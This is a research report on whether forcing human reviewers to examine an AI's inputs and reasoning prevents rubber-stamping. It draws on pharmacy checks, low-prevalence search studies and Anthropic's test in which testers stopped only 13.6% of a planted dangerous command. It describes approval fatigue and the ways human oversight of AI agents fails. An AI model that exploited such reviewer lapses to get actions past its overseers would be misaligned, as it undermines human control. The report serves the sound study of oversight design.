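# Does making reviewers check an AI's inputs and reasoning prevent rubber-stamping?

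## What is forced provenance review, and what would it have to achieve?

Forced provenance review requires a person to examine an AI system's recommendation, along with the inputs and stated reasoning behind it, and to attest to having done so before approving it. It is meant to prevent rubber-stamping. Organisations in medicine, recruitment, lending and public benefits let AI produce recommendations in bulk and rely on a human signature as the safeguard, but the person who signs often approves without looking. The term is not standard, though some regulators already ask for something similar.

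In an invented example, a pharmacist spends an eight-hour shift on repeat prescriptions. An AI system has read the patients' records and recommended 400 renewals, four of them wrongly. One is for metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors avoid when a patient's kidney test score is below 30. The system relied on a score of 58 from fourteen months ago and missed last week's score of 24.

In sign-off, the pharmacist approves a renewal and takes responsibility for it. She has 72 seconds for each if she does nothing else all day. Rubber-stamping means approving items without the scrutiny that approval should certify, as when she approves the metformin because the last ninety renewals were fine. Provenance is the record of the data and sources behind a recommendation and the steps said to lead to it. For the metformin, that would be the old kidney score, its date, the dosing guideline and a line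 stating that kidney function is adequate. An attestation is her recorded statement that she has done a named check. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted literature reviews, extends "provenance" to cover the human side as well: what the model recommended, what people overrode, and which values someone confirmed at the source.

The same problem occurs in real queues. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment software by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a hiring manager who is trained to review every candidate's score but concentrates on those scored green and rejects the red ones after a glance. ICO treats those rejections as rubber-stamped, and so in law as decisions by the machine alone. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), comes close to requiring provenance review. It says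 the reviewer should take into account the data and factors behind every decision, because spot checks leave some decisions unchecked, and the organisation should keep a record of the reviewer's part. California's privacy agency drafted a similar test, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), under which a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Neither text settles how to get a tired reviewer to do this late in a long queue.

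### Four forms of the requirement

"Make them check it" can mean at least four things, and they demand very different amounts of work.

The weakest version of forced provenance review only displays the evidence. The screen shows the kidney score, its date and the system's reasoning next to the metformin recommendation, but the pharmacist doesn't have to read them, so strictly speaking the review isn't forced. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers in food science, states, "Evidence availability does not ensure scrutiny."

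One form of forced provenance review requires an extra click. The approve button stays grey until the pharmacist opens the evidence panel and ticks a box reading "I have reviewed the kidney result". This puts an attestation on file, but it shows only that somebody ticked the box. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists an extra click among the frictions that can slow people down at critical moments and reduce their reliance on AI, so this form may still do some good.

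A stricter rule makes the reviewer produce something from the evidence, such as a retyped value, an answer to a question about the case, or a written reason. If the pharmacist copies the kidney score from the AI's own panel, she will type 58 and approve the error, but if she has to get the latest score from the laboratory record, she will see that it is 24. Writing a reason takes more effort than typing a number, but she can write "kidney function adequate" without looking, and by the fortieth renewal she may well be pasting the phrase in.

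The most demanding form is a commit-first step. The pharmacist sees the request and the patient's record, enters "renew", "change" or "refuse", and only then sees the AI's answer. If she entered "refuse" for the metformin, she now sees that the AI disagrees and has to resolve the disagreement. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-evaluation tool in which reviewers finish their own evaluation before the software sets it beside the AI's, with excerpts from the source document and a rationale for each criterion. A commit-first step alone is not quite a provenance review, since the pharmacist could do it well and never read the AI's reasoning. It also has her do much of the work that the pharmacy bought the AI to save.

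In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, a pharmacy editorial, Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026) point out that "human in the loop" covers both a clinician who quickly dismisses an alert and one who assesses the patient afresh and has the power to overrule the software. They want medication software to disclose the patient data, assumptions and guidance it relied on, flag missing information that could change the answer, and keep its own output separate in the record from what the professional authorised. They present this as a proposal, not as a prospectively validated standard.

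### Catch rates, false rejections and the 99% problem

Judging any of these forms requires a few numbers. The base rate of errors is the share of items reaching the reviewer that are wrong, here 4 in 400, or 1%. The catch rate is the share of wrong items that she stops. If she stops three of the four, it is 75%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct items that she stops. If she stops 12 of the 396 correct renewals, it is about 3%.

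Either rate is easy to perfect if you ignore the other. A pharmacist could catch all four errors by refusing everything, or avoid all needless delays by approving everything. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, the framework psychologists use for distinguishing a signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes the same view and notes that poor interfaces, too little time and flagging attention all make the relevant cues harder to notice. Under this framework, a rule that only makes reviewers more suspicious will raise both rates, whereas one that helps them notice more should raise the catch rate and leave the false rejection rate roughly unchanged. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, scores the two kinds of mistake separately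 for each design it compares.

When only 1% of renewals contain errors, a wary pharmacist delays many correct ones. In a batch of 400, four would contain errors. If she catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 3% of correct renewals, she stops 15 renewals, of which 12 were fine. If she wrongly rejects 10%, she holds up about 40 patients whose renewals were fine to find at most four errors.

The low base rate also spoils the most popular evidence of rubber-stamping, a high approval rate. A perfect reviewer of this queue stops four renewals and approves 396, which is 99%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate, then

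approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

With *b* at 0.01, the whole distance between catching nothing and catching everything moves the approval rate by one percentage point.

| Reviewer | Wrong renewals stopped (of 4) | Correct renewals stopped (of 396) | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 4 | 0 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Stops four at random, all correct | 0 | 4 | 99% |
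| Careful but fallible | 3 | 12 | 96.25% |

A perfect reviewer and a random one can have the same approval rate, so a high rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) relies on such a rate when it infers that users click reflexively because they approve 97% of a coding agent's permission prompts. The company's test with a planted dangerous command, which reviewers stopped 13.6% of the time, is much better evidence. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* correctly counts routine agreement against reviewers if they also cannot show that they genuinely assessed the outputs.

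Measuring a catch rate directly usually requires seeded errors, which are known mistakes added to the queue, because the errors that reviewers miss otherwise go unnoticed. Even if every error were later found, four in a shift would be too few to estimate the rate precisely, since the measured rate could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

### Overreliance, automation bias and cognitive forcing

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Overreliance is easy to confuse with rubber-stamping, which means approving answers without looking at them. A pharmacist who never looks is rubber-stamping every item, but she overrelies only on the four that are wrong. She could also overrely without rubber-stamping if she studied the metformin case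 with care, found the stated reasoning convincing, and approved it.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Aviation researchers described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review also reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Expertise helped, but not nearly enough to make a reviewer's signature a sufficient safeguard.

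A cognitive forcing function is a step built into a task to interrupt quick judgement and prompt deliberate thought. Examples in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and asking someone to rule out an alternative. Every form of forced provenance review except the display form is an attempt at a cognitive forcing function.

### Two rival hypotheses

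The hopeful view, which this report calls the scrutiny hypothesis, is that people rubber-stamp because approving takes less effort than checking, so making the two take about the same effort would remove most of the temptation to skip the check. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, describe this asymmetry in AI writing tools, where users can accept a whole batch of suggestions with one click but must evaluate and act on each suggestion to accept only some. Consistent with this, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a finding that automation bias is particularly pronounced where interfaces encourage default acceptance and prompt for neither justification nor independent verification. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, likewise want developers to build in "strategic points of friction".

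The click-through hypothesis is that reviewers will treat the requirement as one more thing to click past. Mitchell and colleagues themselves describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, and there is no obvious reason an attestation box would be different. Workload can have the same effect. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically issued welfare debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. A tick-box would probably not have changed those targets.

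If forced provenance review restores scrutiny, reviewers should stop more seeded errors without stopping many more correct items. If reviewers just click through it, they should catch about the same share of errors as before, but every item, right or wrong, will now carry an attestation.

Total review time is a poorer guide, because both hypotheses predict that it will increase. Twenty extra seconds per renewal add two hours and thirteen minutes to the pharmacist's shift whether or not she reads anything. Differences in time between cases would be more informative, because a pharmacist who is reading should slow down at the odd cases, such as the metformin renewal with the fourteen-month-old test, while one who is only clicking should spend the same few seconds on every renewal.

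Repeated use is probably the best way to tell restored scrutiny from a click-through habit. Restored scrutiny should last from the first renewal to the four-hundredth and from the first week to the tenth, whereas a click-through habit would show as an early gain that fades as reviewers spend less time on each item. A brief experiment with an unfamiliar screen could therefore support the scrutiny hypothesis and still mislead about how reviewers behave in an ordinary working month.

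If reviewers click through the checks without doing them, they waste hours and leave four hundred attestations on file that make the system look safe. EDPS warns that organisations that rely on human checks may put off testing and improving the system itself. Some forms of review may hold up better than others. Ticking a box could become a reflex within a day, while fetching a laboratory value remains an effective check.

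### Has anyone tested the whole package?

A decisive trial would study professionals who sign off on a high volume of AI recommendations in their real work. It would randomly select some of them and require them to open, check and attest to the inputs and reasoning behind every recommendation. It would also plant errors among the recommendations at a realistically low rate and run long enough for habits to form. A non-exhaustive search found no such trial.

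Existing studies only come close to testing forced provenance review. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* reports a randomised trial in which licensed US pharmacists each did 100 mock verifications with AI help and 100 without. The trial covered the relevant profession and a fair number of repetitions, but it varied whether the screen showed the AI's certainty, so it tested only the display.

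Tao and colleagues tested the effect of requiring a written reason. They gave 129 students in a university data science course eight AI suggestions for revising a short proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Some students simply chose which suggestions to accept, while others had to justify each choice in writing. The requirement lowered acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%, while acceptance of sound ones was 81% without it and 86% with it. Students therefore caught 59% of the flawed suggestions instead of 35%, with no increase in false rejections, as the scrutiny hypothesis predicts. But half the items were wrong rather than one in a hundred, each student reviewed eight rather than 400, and many of the written reasons were superficial. The experiment doesn't show whether the gain would last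 through a month of shifts.

Studies of forcing steps in general have produced conflicting results. Buçinca and colleagues found that such steps reduced overreliance among 199 online participants, but *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* found no improvement when physicians had to make an independent assessment. The case for or against forced provenance review therefore has to rely on studies of its parts.

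## Why do reviewers miss rare errors in a long queue?

A forced check will work only if it counters whatever makes reviewers miss errors. Psychologists offer three main explanations. Vigilance, the capacity to keep watching for something that seldom happens, may decline over a long shift. The low-prevalence effect means that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they are well rested. Habituation means that people respond less to something the more often they see it, so a reviewer who reads a prompt carefully on Monday may click through it by reflex by Friday.

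These explanations suggest different remedies. A break should restore vigilance, more frequent errors should weaken the low-prevalence effect, and an unfamiliar prompt should undo habituation. None of these remedies would help much if the pharmacist skims because she has concluded, perhaps sensibly, that careful checking isn't worth her time.

### Does attention run down over a shift?

In vigilance experiments, participants watch or listen for an occasional signal that differs from the rest. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe a decline in vigilance as well documented in the laboratory. The pharmacist might seem to follow the same pattern, becoming much less attentive by late afternoon than in the morning.

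*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, however, that the signals in those experiments are fleeting. A participant who drifts off for a second loses the signal for good, whereas a mammogram or a renewal request stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Kunar and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the decline may not occur in clinical mammography, where finding signs of disease is motivating in itself. The laboratory findings are therefore weak evidence that a tiring shift caused the missed metformin error, though 400 near-identical renewals may well be less interesting than a day of mammograms.

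### The low-prevalence effect

The best-known demonstration is a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. As Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) describe it, participants searched greyscale displays of semi-transparent, overlapping objects for a tool, much as a baggage screener searches an X-ray for a weapon. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Checking a prescription is a different task, but if the same miss rates applied to the four errors the pharmacist has to catch each shift, she would on average miss one every three or four shifts at 7% and more than one a shift at 30%.

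Wolfe and colleagues proposed that after a long run of correct "no tool" answers, people give up each search sooner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that some misses were slips in pressing the keys. They had 20 young adults search 1,400 displays each, with tools in 50%, 10% or 2% of them. Half did the ordinary task and missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools respectively, much as in the original experiment. The others could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. Many of the misses in the ordinary task were apparently tools that people had noticed just after pressing the wrong key.

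Hasty key presses don't seem to explain every miss, so an undo button probably couldn't replace a provenance review. Participants in that experiment answered in under three seconds on average, but rarity also seems to affect radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an urban hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half the cases had cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* (2013), a news summary, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the special session. Prevalence wasn't the only difference between the two settings, since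 readers in the special session weren't deciding whether to call a real patient back. Still, this is the most relevant result for the pharmacist, because it comes from professionals doing their ordinary job.

Some studies have found no effect. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 radiology study in which prevalence did not significantly affect accuracy, and *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large effect overall, with no reliable difference between novices and professionals. They also found signs that its size is exaggerated, since smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons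 had usable data. The effect was also larger when participants were told after every answer whether they were right, and a pharmacist approving renewals usually isn't told.

Caruso and colleagues also separated two possible causes of the extra misses. In signal detection, sensitivity is how well someone can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they want before they call something a target. Rarity had no significant effect on sensitivity, but it shifted the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent". The pharmacist would then still be able to tell a bad renewal from a good one, but she would want stronger evidence before stopping it. She would miss more errors but delay fewer patients unnecessarily. Fleck and Mitroff's participants showed the same trade-off. Without the correction key, they falsely reported a tool in 0.70% of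 displays without one when tools were common and in 0.06% when tools were rare.

Kunar and colleagues tested a remedy that pushed the criterion back without improving sensitivity. They asked untrained volunteers to look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block, they told one group that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%, whatever their real score. Those volunteers missed fewer cancers than a group given no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms and were no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. A warning that reads "AI makes mistakes, please check carefully" might well have the same effect on the pharmacist, who would catch more errors but also wrongly flag more renewals, to the detriment of patients whose renewals were fine.

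Slowing people down has a poor record as well. Fleck and Mitroff describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which miss rates stayed relatively high even when fast answers were penalised with "speeding tickets". *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews several attempted remedies from the same laboratory, including forced slowing and paired searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. Kunar and colleagues, however, list double reading among the methods that have worked. This research gives little support to a forced review that only disables the approve button for twenty seconds.

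Kunar and colleagues also cite a finding that is more promising for provenance review: the effect shrank when researchers turned a search task into one of matching similar items. Comparing the AI's kidney score with the laboratory's latest one is closer to matching than looking through a patient's record for anything that might be wrong, which is a search. This is only an analogy, but it gives a reason to expect more from a step that sends the pharmacist to a specific value than from one that tells her to be careful.

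The average error rate may also understate the pharmacist's difficulty, because some kinds of error are much rarer than others. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied data from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If errors make up 1% of renewals and outdated kidney scores cause one error in ten, she sees that kind of error in only 0.1% of renewals. Seeded errors may help only with the kinds of error that the organisation thinks to plant. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested seeding by adding known targets, with feedback, to a letter search. The added targets reduced misses, but the benefit for a given letter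 depended on how often that letter appeared among them.

### Habituation and Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Habituation is a response to the prompt rather than to the rarity of errors. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and described the same approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues warn about.

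In August 2026, Anthropic published a much more direct test. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. For comparison, auto mode, in which an automated classifier judges each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

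Human review looks even worse when we compare which commands the testers and the classifier stopped. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. Neither stopped another 110. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, so these reviewers would have added almost nothing as a second safeguard.

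Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could declining vigilance, or the low-prevalence effect if testers learned from the many harmless prompts that danger was rare. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures also come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random, and testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

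It is more puzzling that testers missed about 83% of the early dangerous commands, far more than the 30% of rare tools that participants missed in Wolfe's experiment. Fatigue within a session can't explain that. Some testers may have already formed the habit using other software, and some may not have recognised the danger, although Anthropic calls the commands clearly dangerous. Testers probably did worse because they were trying to code and the prompts kept interrupting them, whereas Wolfe's participants had nothing to do but search. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents generally, whose users have to pursue their own goal and oversee the system at the same time. The pharmacist is somewhere in between, because her job is both to review renewals and to get through them all.

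### How much weight can the test bear?

Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default for most of its plans, and it had commercial reasons to want that result. It says that auto mode makes models built for long-running work more practical, and that business customers who adopted it produced about 25% more code submissions. In Anthropic's own earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and the company called the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action manually. It still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that confirmation fatigue is real, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

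The test conditions could bias the result in either direction. Testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual. But they were working in a special environment, so they would not have lost a database of their own. A developer whose own files are at stake has more reason to read the prompt. Anthropic also does not report a false rejection rate for the testers, so some of the 13.6% may reflect a general tendency to reject.

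The 13.6% figure is still useful, because the testers' real catch rate would have to be several times higher to count as a safeguard. But the figure measures what people do when a prompt interrupts other work, so it shouldn't be used to estimate what professionals catch when review is their task.

Anthropic's usage data are harder to interpret. By August users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which is plausible because plans arrive less often and concern something the user cares about. But a user may also reject a plan without having caught an error, because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind. If they also reject the second draft, one disagreement could count as two rejections.

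Even reviewers who read and think about an agent's recommendations may not judge them independently. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. These were judgement calls, often with more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake.

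### Is skimming a sensible use of attention?

Skimming could also be a reasonable decision. Suppose that a proper check takes the pharmacist one minute and that one renewal in 100 is wrong. Even if she recognises every error she sees, she spends an average of 100 minutes checking for each one she finds. That is probably worthwhile for a drug that could injure someone, but clearly not for a coding agent's request to list the files in a folder.

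The more an AI produces, the stronger this argument gets. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, employees built tools to monitor the agents, which is a way of choosing where to look. Users of Claude Code seem to make a similar choice as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant it more autonomy with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's figures, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*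 (2026). Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how people oversee the agent.

That would also explain why users reject many plans but few commands. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Reading the plan and then approving the commands with little scrutiny saves a lot of effort, but it fails when the agent does something that wasn't in the plan.

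The opposing view is that people don't choose to miss rare things. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher behind the mammography study argues that we have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this part of our behaviour, and that telling yourself the search is important won't fix it. Experiments only partly support this. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, though prevalence mattered more than reward. Kunar and colleagues found that volunteers missed fewer cancers when the instructions stressed the medical importance of the task. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses in a meaningless letter search but not with mammograms, so an attestation may not make a pharmacist who already cares about her patients more vigilant.

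Deliberate choice probably explains more of what happens with permission prompts than with mammograms. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Those users chose to skip reviews, whereas a radiologist who overlooks a tumour did not choose to miss it. But a choice that is sensible for the reviewer can still be bad for everyone else. A pharmacist who skips a check saves a minute, while the patient who takes the metformin bears the risk.

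If reviewers miss errors because their attention lapses, a required step could help by interrupting automatic approval, as long as the answer changes from case to case. Asking for the date of the latest kidney test meets this condition, but an identical attestation box doesn't, because it is just another repeated prompt.

If skimming is a choice, reviewers will look for the easiest way to satisfy the rule, and a step will work only where doing it properly takes little more effort than faking it. It would then make sense to require the step only for renewals that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose that 40 of the 400 renewals rely on a test more than a year old, and that three of the four errors are among them. A forced check on those 40 would find an error in up to 7.5% of cases instead of 1%, for a tenth of the effort. It should also weaken the low-prevalence effect, because errors would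 be more common among the cases the reviewer has to check. The drawback is that nobody would have to check the renewal containing the fourth error.

Requiring the step for all 400 could lead reviewers to avoid it altogether. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

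## What does a pharmacist's final check catch, with and without AI advice?

Pharmacists already work under a rule much like one that makes reviewers check an AI's inputs and reasoning. Before a patient gets a filled prescription, a pharmacist has to compare the bottle's contents with the doctor's order, then accept or reject them. Researchers have measured how many errors this check catches and, more recently, how AI advice changes the result.

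### How the final check works

A technician or a robot counts the tablets into a bottle and labels it. The pharmacist reads the prescription and compares the tablets with a close-up reference image of the prescribed drug, checking their colour, shape, imprint (the letters or numbers stamped on them) and score (the groove for splitting them). She accepts the fill if everything matches; otherwise, she rejects it and someone refills the bottle.

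Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* that most pharmacists do the final check with the bottle in hand, though the industry is moving towards photographs of the contents. They cite estimates that pharmacists spend 30% to 48% of their time verifying and dispensing. During the check, pharmacists often also look for drug interactions, confirm the tablet count and read over the patient's directions.

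This check of the product is separate from order verification, in which a pharmacist decides whether the drug and dose suit the patient. The metformin renewal is an order-verification problem, and a bottle check would never catch it because the bottle would contain exactly the metformin that the AI recommended. The bottle check is also a matching task, in which the rarity of errors seems to reduce detection less, so the catch rate for bottles is probably higher than the catch rate for renewals.

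### Why the error figures disagree

The highest catch rates come from studies that planted errors in simulated pharmacy orders and medication carts. Checkers found 93% to 97% of the errors, according to a 2003 summary in the trade magazine Pharmacy Times. These were independent double checks, made by a second person who had formed their own judgement.

Audits, in which someone rechecks finished prescriptions, find much higher error rates. In one study that Pharmacy Times describes, pharmacists rechecked 5,700 prescriptions awaiting pickup and found errors in 4.2%, half of them potentially clinically significant. In another, they compared 15,600 completed prescription forms with their labels and found discrepancies in 2.6%. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory gives a lower rate of 1.7% (77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions), which is still about four errors a day in a pharmacy that fills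 250 prescriptions daily.

Pharmacists appear to make very few errors when the count comes from voluntary reports. Gorbach (2013), in *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, counted 92 reported errors in a year when 50 hospital pharmacists verified 1,887,751 orders. That is 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders, about 1/350 of the Pennsylvania figure.

Part of the gap exists because Gorbach studied order verification in a hospital, while the audits covered finished prescriptions. The methods also measure different quantities. If *b* is the share of items wrong before the check and *c* is the catch rate, seeding estimates *c*. An audit estimates *b*(1 − *c*), the share of all items still wrong after the check. Voluntary reports estimate *rb*(1 − *c*), where *r* is the share of those remaining errors that somebody notices and reports.

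The seeded and audited figures are hard to reconcile. If pharmacists caught 95% of bad fills and 1.7% of prescriptions were still wrong afterwards, then 34% must have been wrong before the check, and no pharmacy could work with that many errors. Counting only the potentially significant errors in the 5,700 prescriptions doesn't resolve the conflict, because 2.1% remaining after a 95% catch rate would imply that 42% were wrong to begin with. If 5% of fills were wrong before the check, for example, an audit figure of 1.7% would mean that pharmacists catch about two-thirds of them.

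The routine catch rate is therefore probably well below 93%. People in a simulation know they are being tested, planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and a designated second checker may look harder than a pharmacist halfway through a shift. Audits have their own bias, since a strict auditor may count as errors small departures from the prescription that a pharmacist would knowingly let pass.

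The problem with voluntary reports is *r*. Somebody has to notice an error before anyone can report it, and often that is the patient. Patients detected 50% of the 19,550 errors covered by *Trends in dispensing errors reported in Finnish community pharmacies in 2015–2020*, their relatives another 7%, and pharmacy staff only 30%. A patient may notice that this month's tablets are a different colour, but few would notice that a dose is unsafe for their kidneys. In a survey in *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a third of Nebraska pharmacists said they had been involved in at least one error in the previous six months. At four errors a day, a single pharmacy would make several hundred in that time, so pharmacists apparently never hear about most of them.

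Even two serious searches for the same kind of event can find different cases. The National Academies describe a study of harm from medicines in which only 12% of the events detected were found by both chart review and computerised surveillance. An organisation that judged its AI sign-off by the complaints it received would have a similar problem, because very few reported errors could mean that its reviewers were careful or that nobody was in a position to notice the errors.

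### Orders per shift

The Houston reports may still be useful for comparing busy shifts with quiet ones, if pharmacists were about equally likely to report errors in both. Gorbach found that error rates rose with the number of orders each pharmacist verified. *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely?* (Ross, 2015) gives the rates as 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when a pharmacist verified 100 to 200 orders, 8.44 at 201 to 400, and 11.11 above 400. The invented pharmacist, with her 400 renewals, falls just below the group with the highest error rate. Most of the pharmacists, 31 of 50, had at least one reported error (Drug Topics, *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs*, 2015).

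Pharmacists also have more chances to err in a busier shift, so errors per shift would rise even if the risk for each order stayed the same. The per-shift figures don't fit the overall rate of 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders either. Even if every shift in the lowest group had the full 200 orders, 2.58 errors per 100 shifts would be about 13 per 100,000 orders, and the rate for the middle group is higher still. The figures could be right if pharmacists verified most orders in very quiet shifts. They would make more sense as errors per 100,000 orders, which would mean that the risk for each order more than quadrupled from the lowest group to the highest. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain.

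Data from community pharmacies support this. Pharmacy Times' *Understaffing Leads to Mistakes, Burnout in the Pharmacy* describes a study of 672 pharmacies in early 2003. Pharmacists filled an average of 14.1 prescriptions an hour, which allowed just over four minutes for each, compared with the invented pharmacist's 72 seconds. The risk of dispensing a potentially harmful combination of drugs rose by 3% for each additional prescription per hour.

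Workloads have grown since then. US pharmacies dispensed 6.7 billion prescriptions in 2022, up from nearly 4 billion in 2009 (UConn, 2025). UConn also cites a report in which three-quarters of pharmacists rated their workload as high or extremely high. A forced review that adds time to every item would increase that workload unless it removed some other work. AI advice appeals to pharmacies partly because it might speed up the check.

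### What AI advice changed

Lester, Rowell and colleagues tested this with mock verifications in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025). Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with reference images. Each made 200 decisions, 100 of them with AI advice. Half of the pharmacists saw boxes showing whether, according to the AI, the imprint, colour, shape and score matched the prescription. The other half saw the same boxes plus a chart of the AI's confidence, built from 50 separate predictions for each photograph.

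The AI normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose the photographs so that it identified only 79 of every 100 correctly. Its advice to accept or reject was right for 82, because in three cases it mistook a wrong pill for another wrong pill and still recommended rejecting it. The table gives the share of fills that pharmacists stopped in each situation. The percentages without AI come from a separate set of photographs, so they don't vary with the advice.

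| Situation, with number of fills per pharmacist | No AI | Match boxes | Match boxes and confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong pill, AI recommends rejecting (22) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI recommends accepting (2) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill, AI recommends accepting (60) | 5.4% | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Right pill, AI recommends rejecting (16) | 5.4% | 18.8% | 13.8% |

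When the AI correctly recommended rejecting a fill, pharmacists missed fewer than one wrong pill in ten, compared with nearly one in five when they worked alone. The clear harm from bad advice was an increase in false rejections. When the AI wrongly recommended rejecting a correct fill, pharmacists who saw only the match boxes did so 18.8% of the time, more than three times their false rejection rate without AI. With 16 such fills and 15 pharmacists in each group, that figure rests on 240 decisions, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. Each false rejection would mean rechecking or refilling a bottle that was ready to go.

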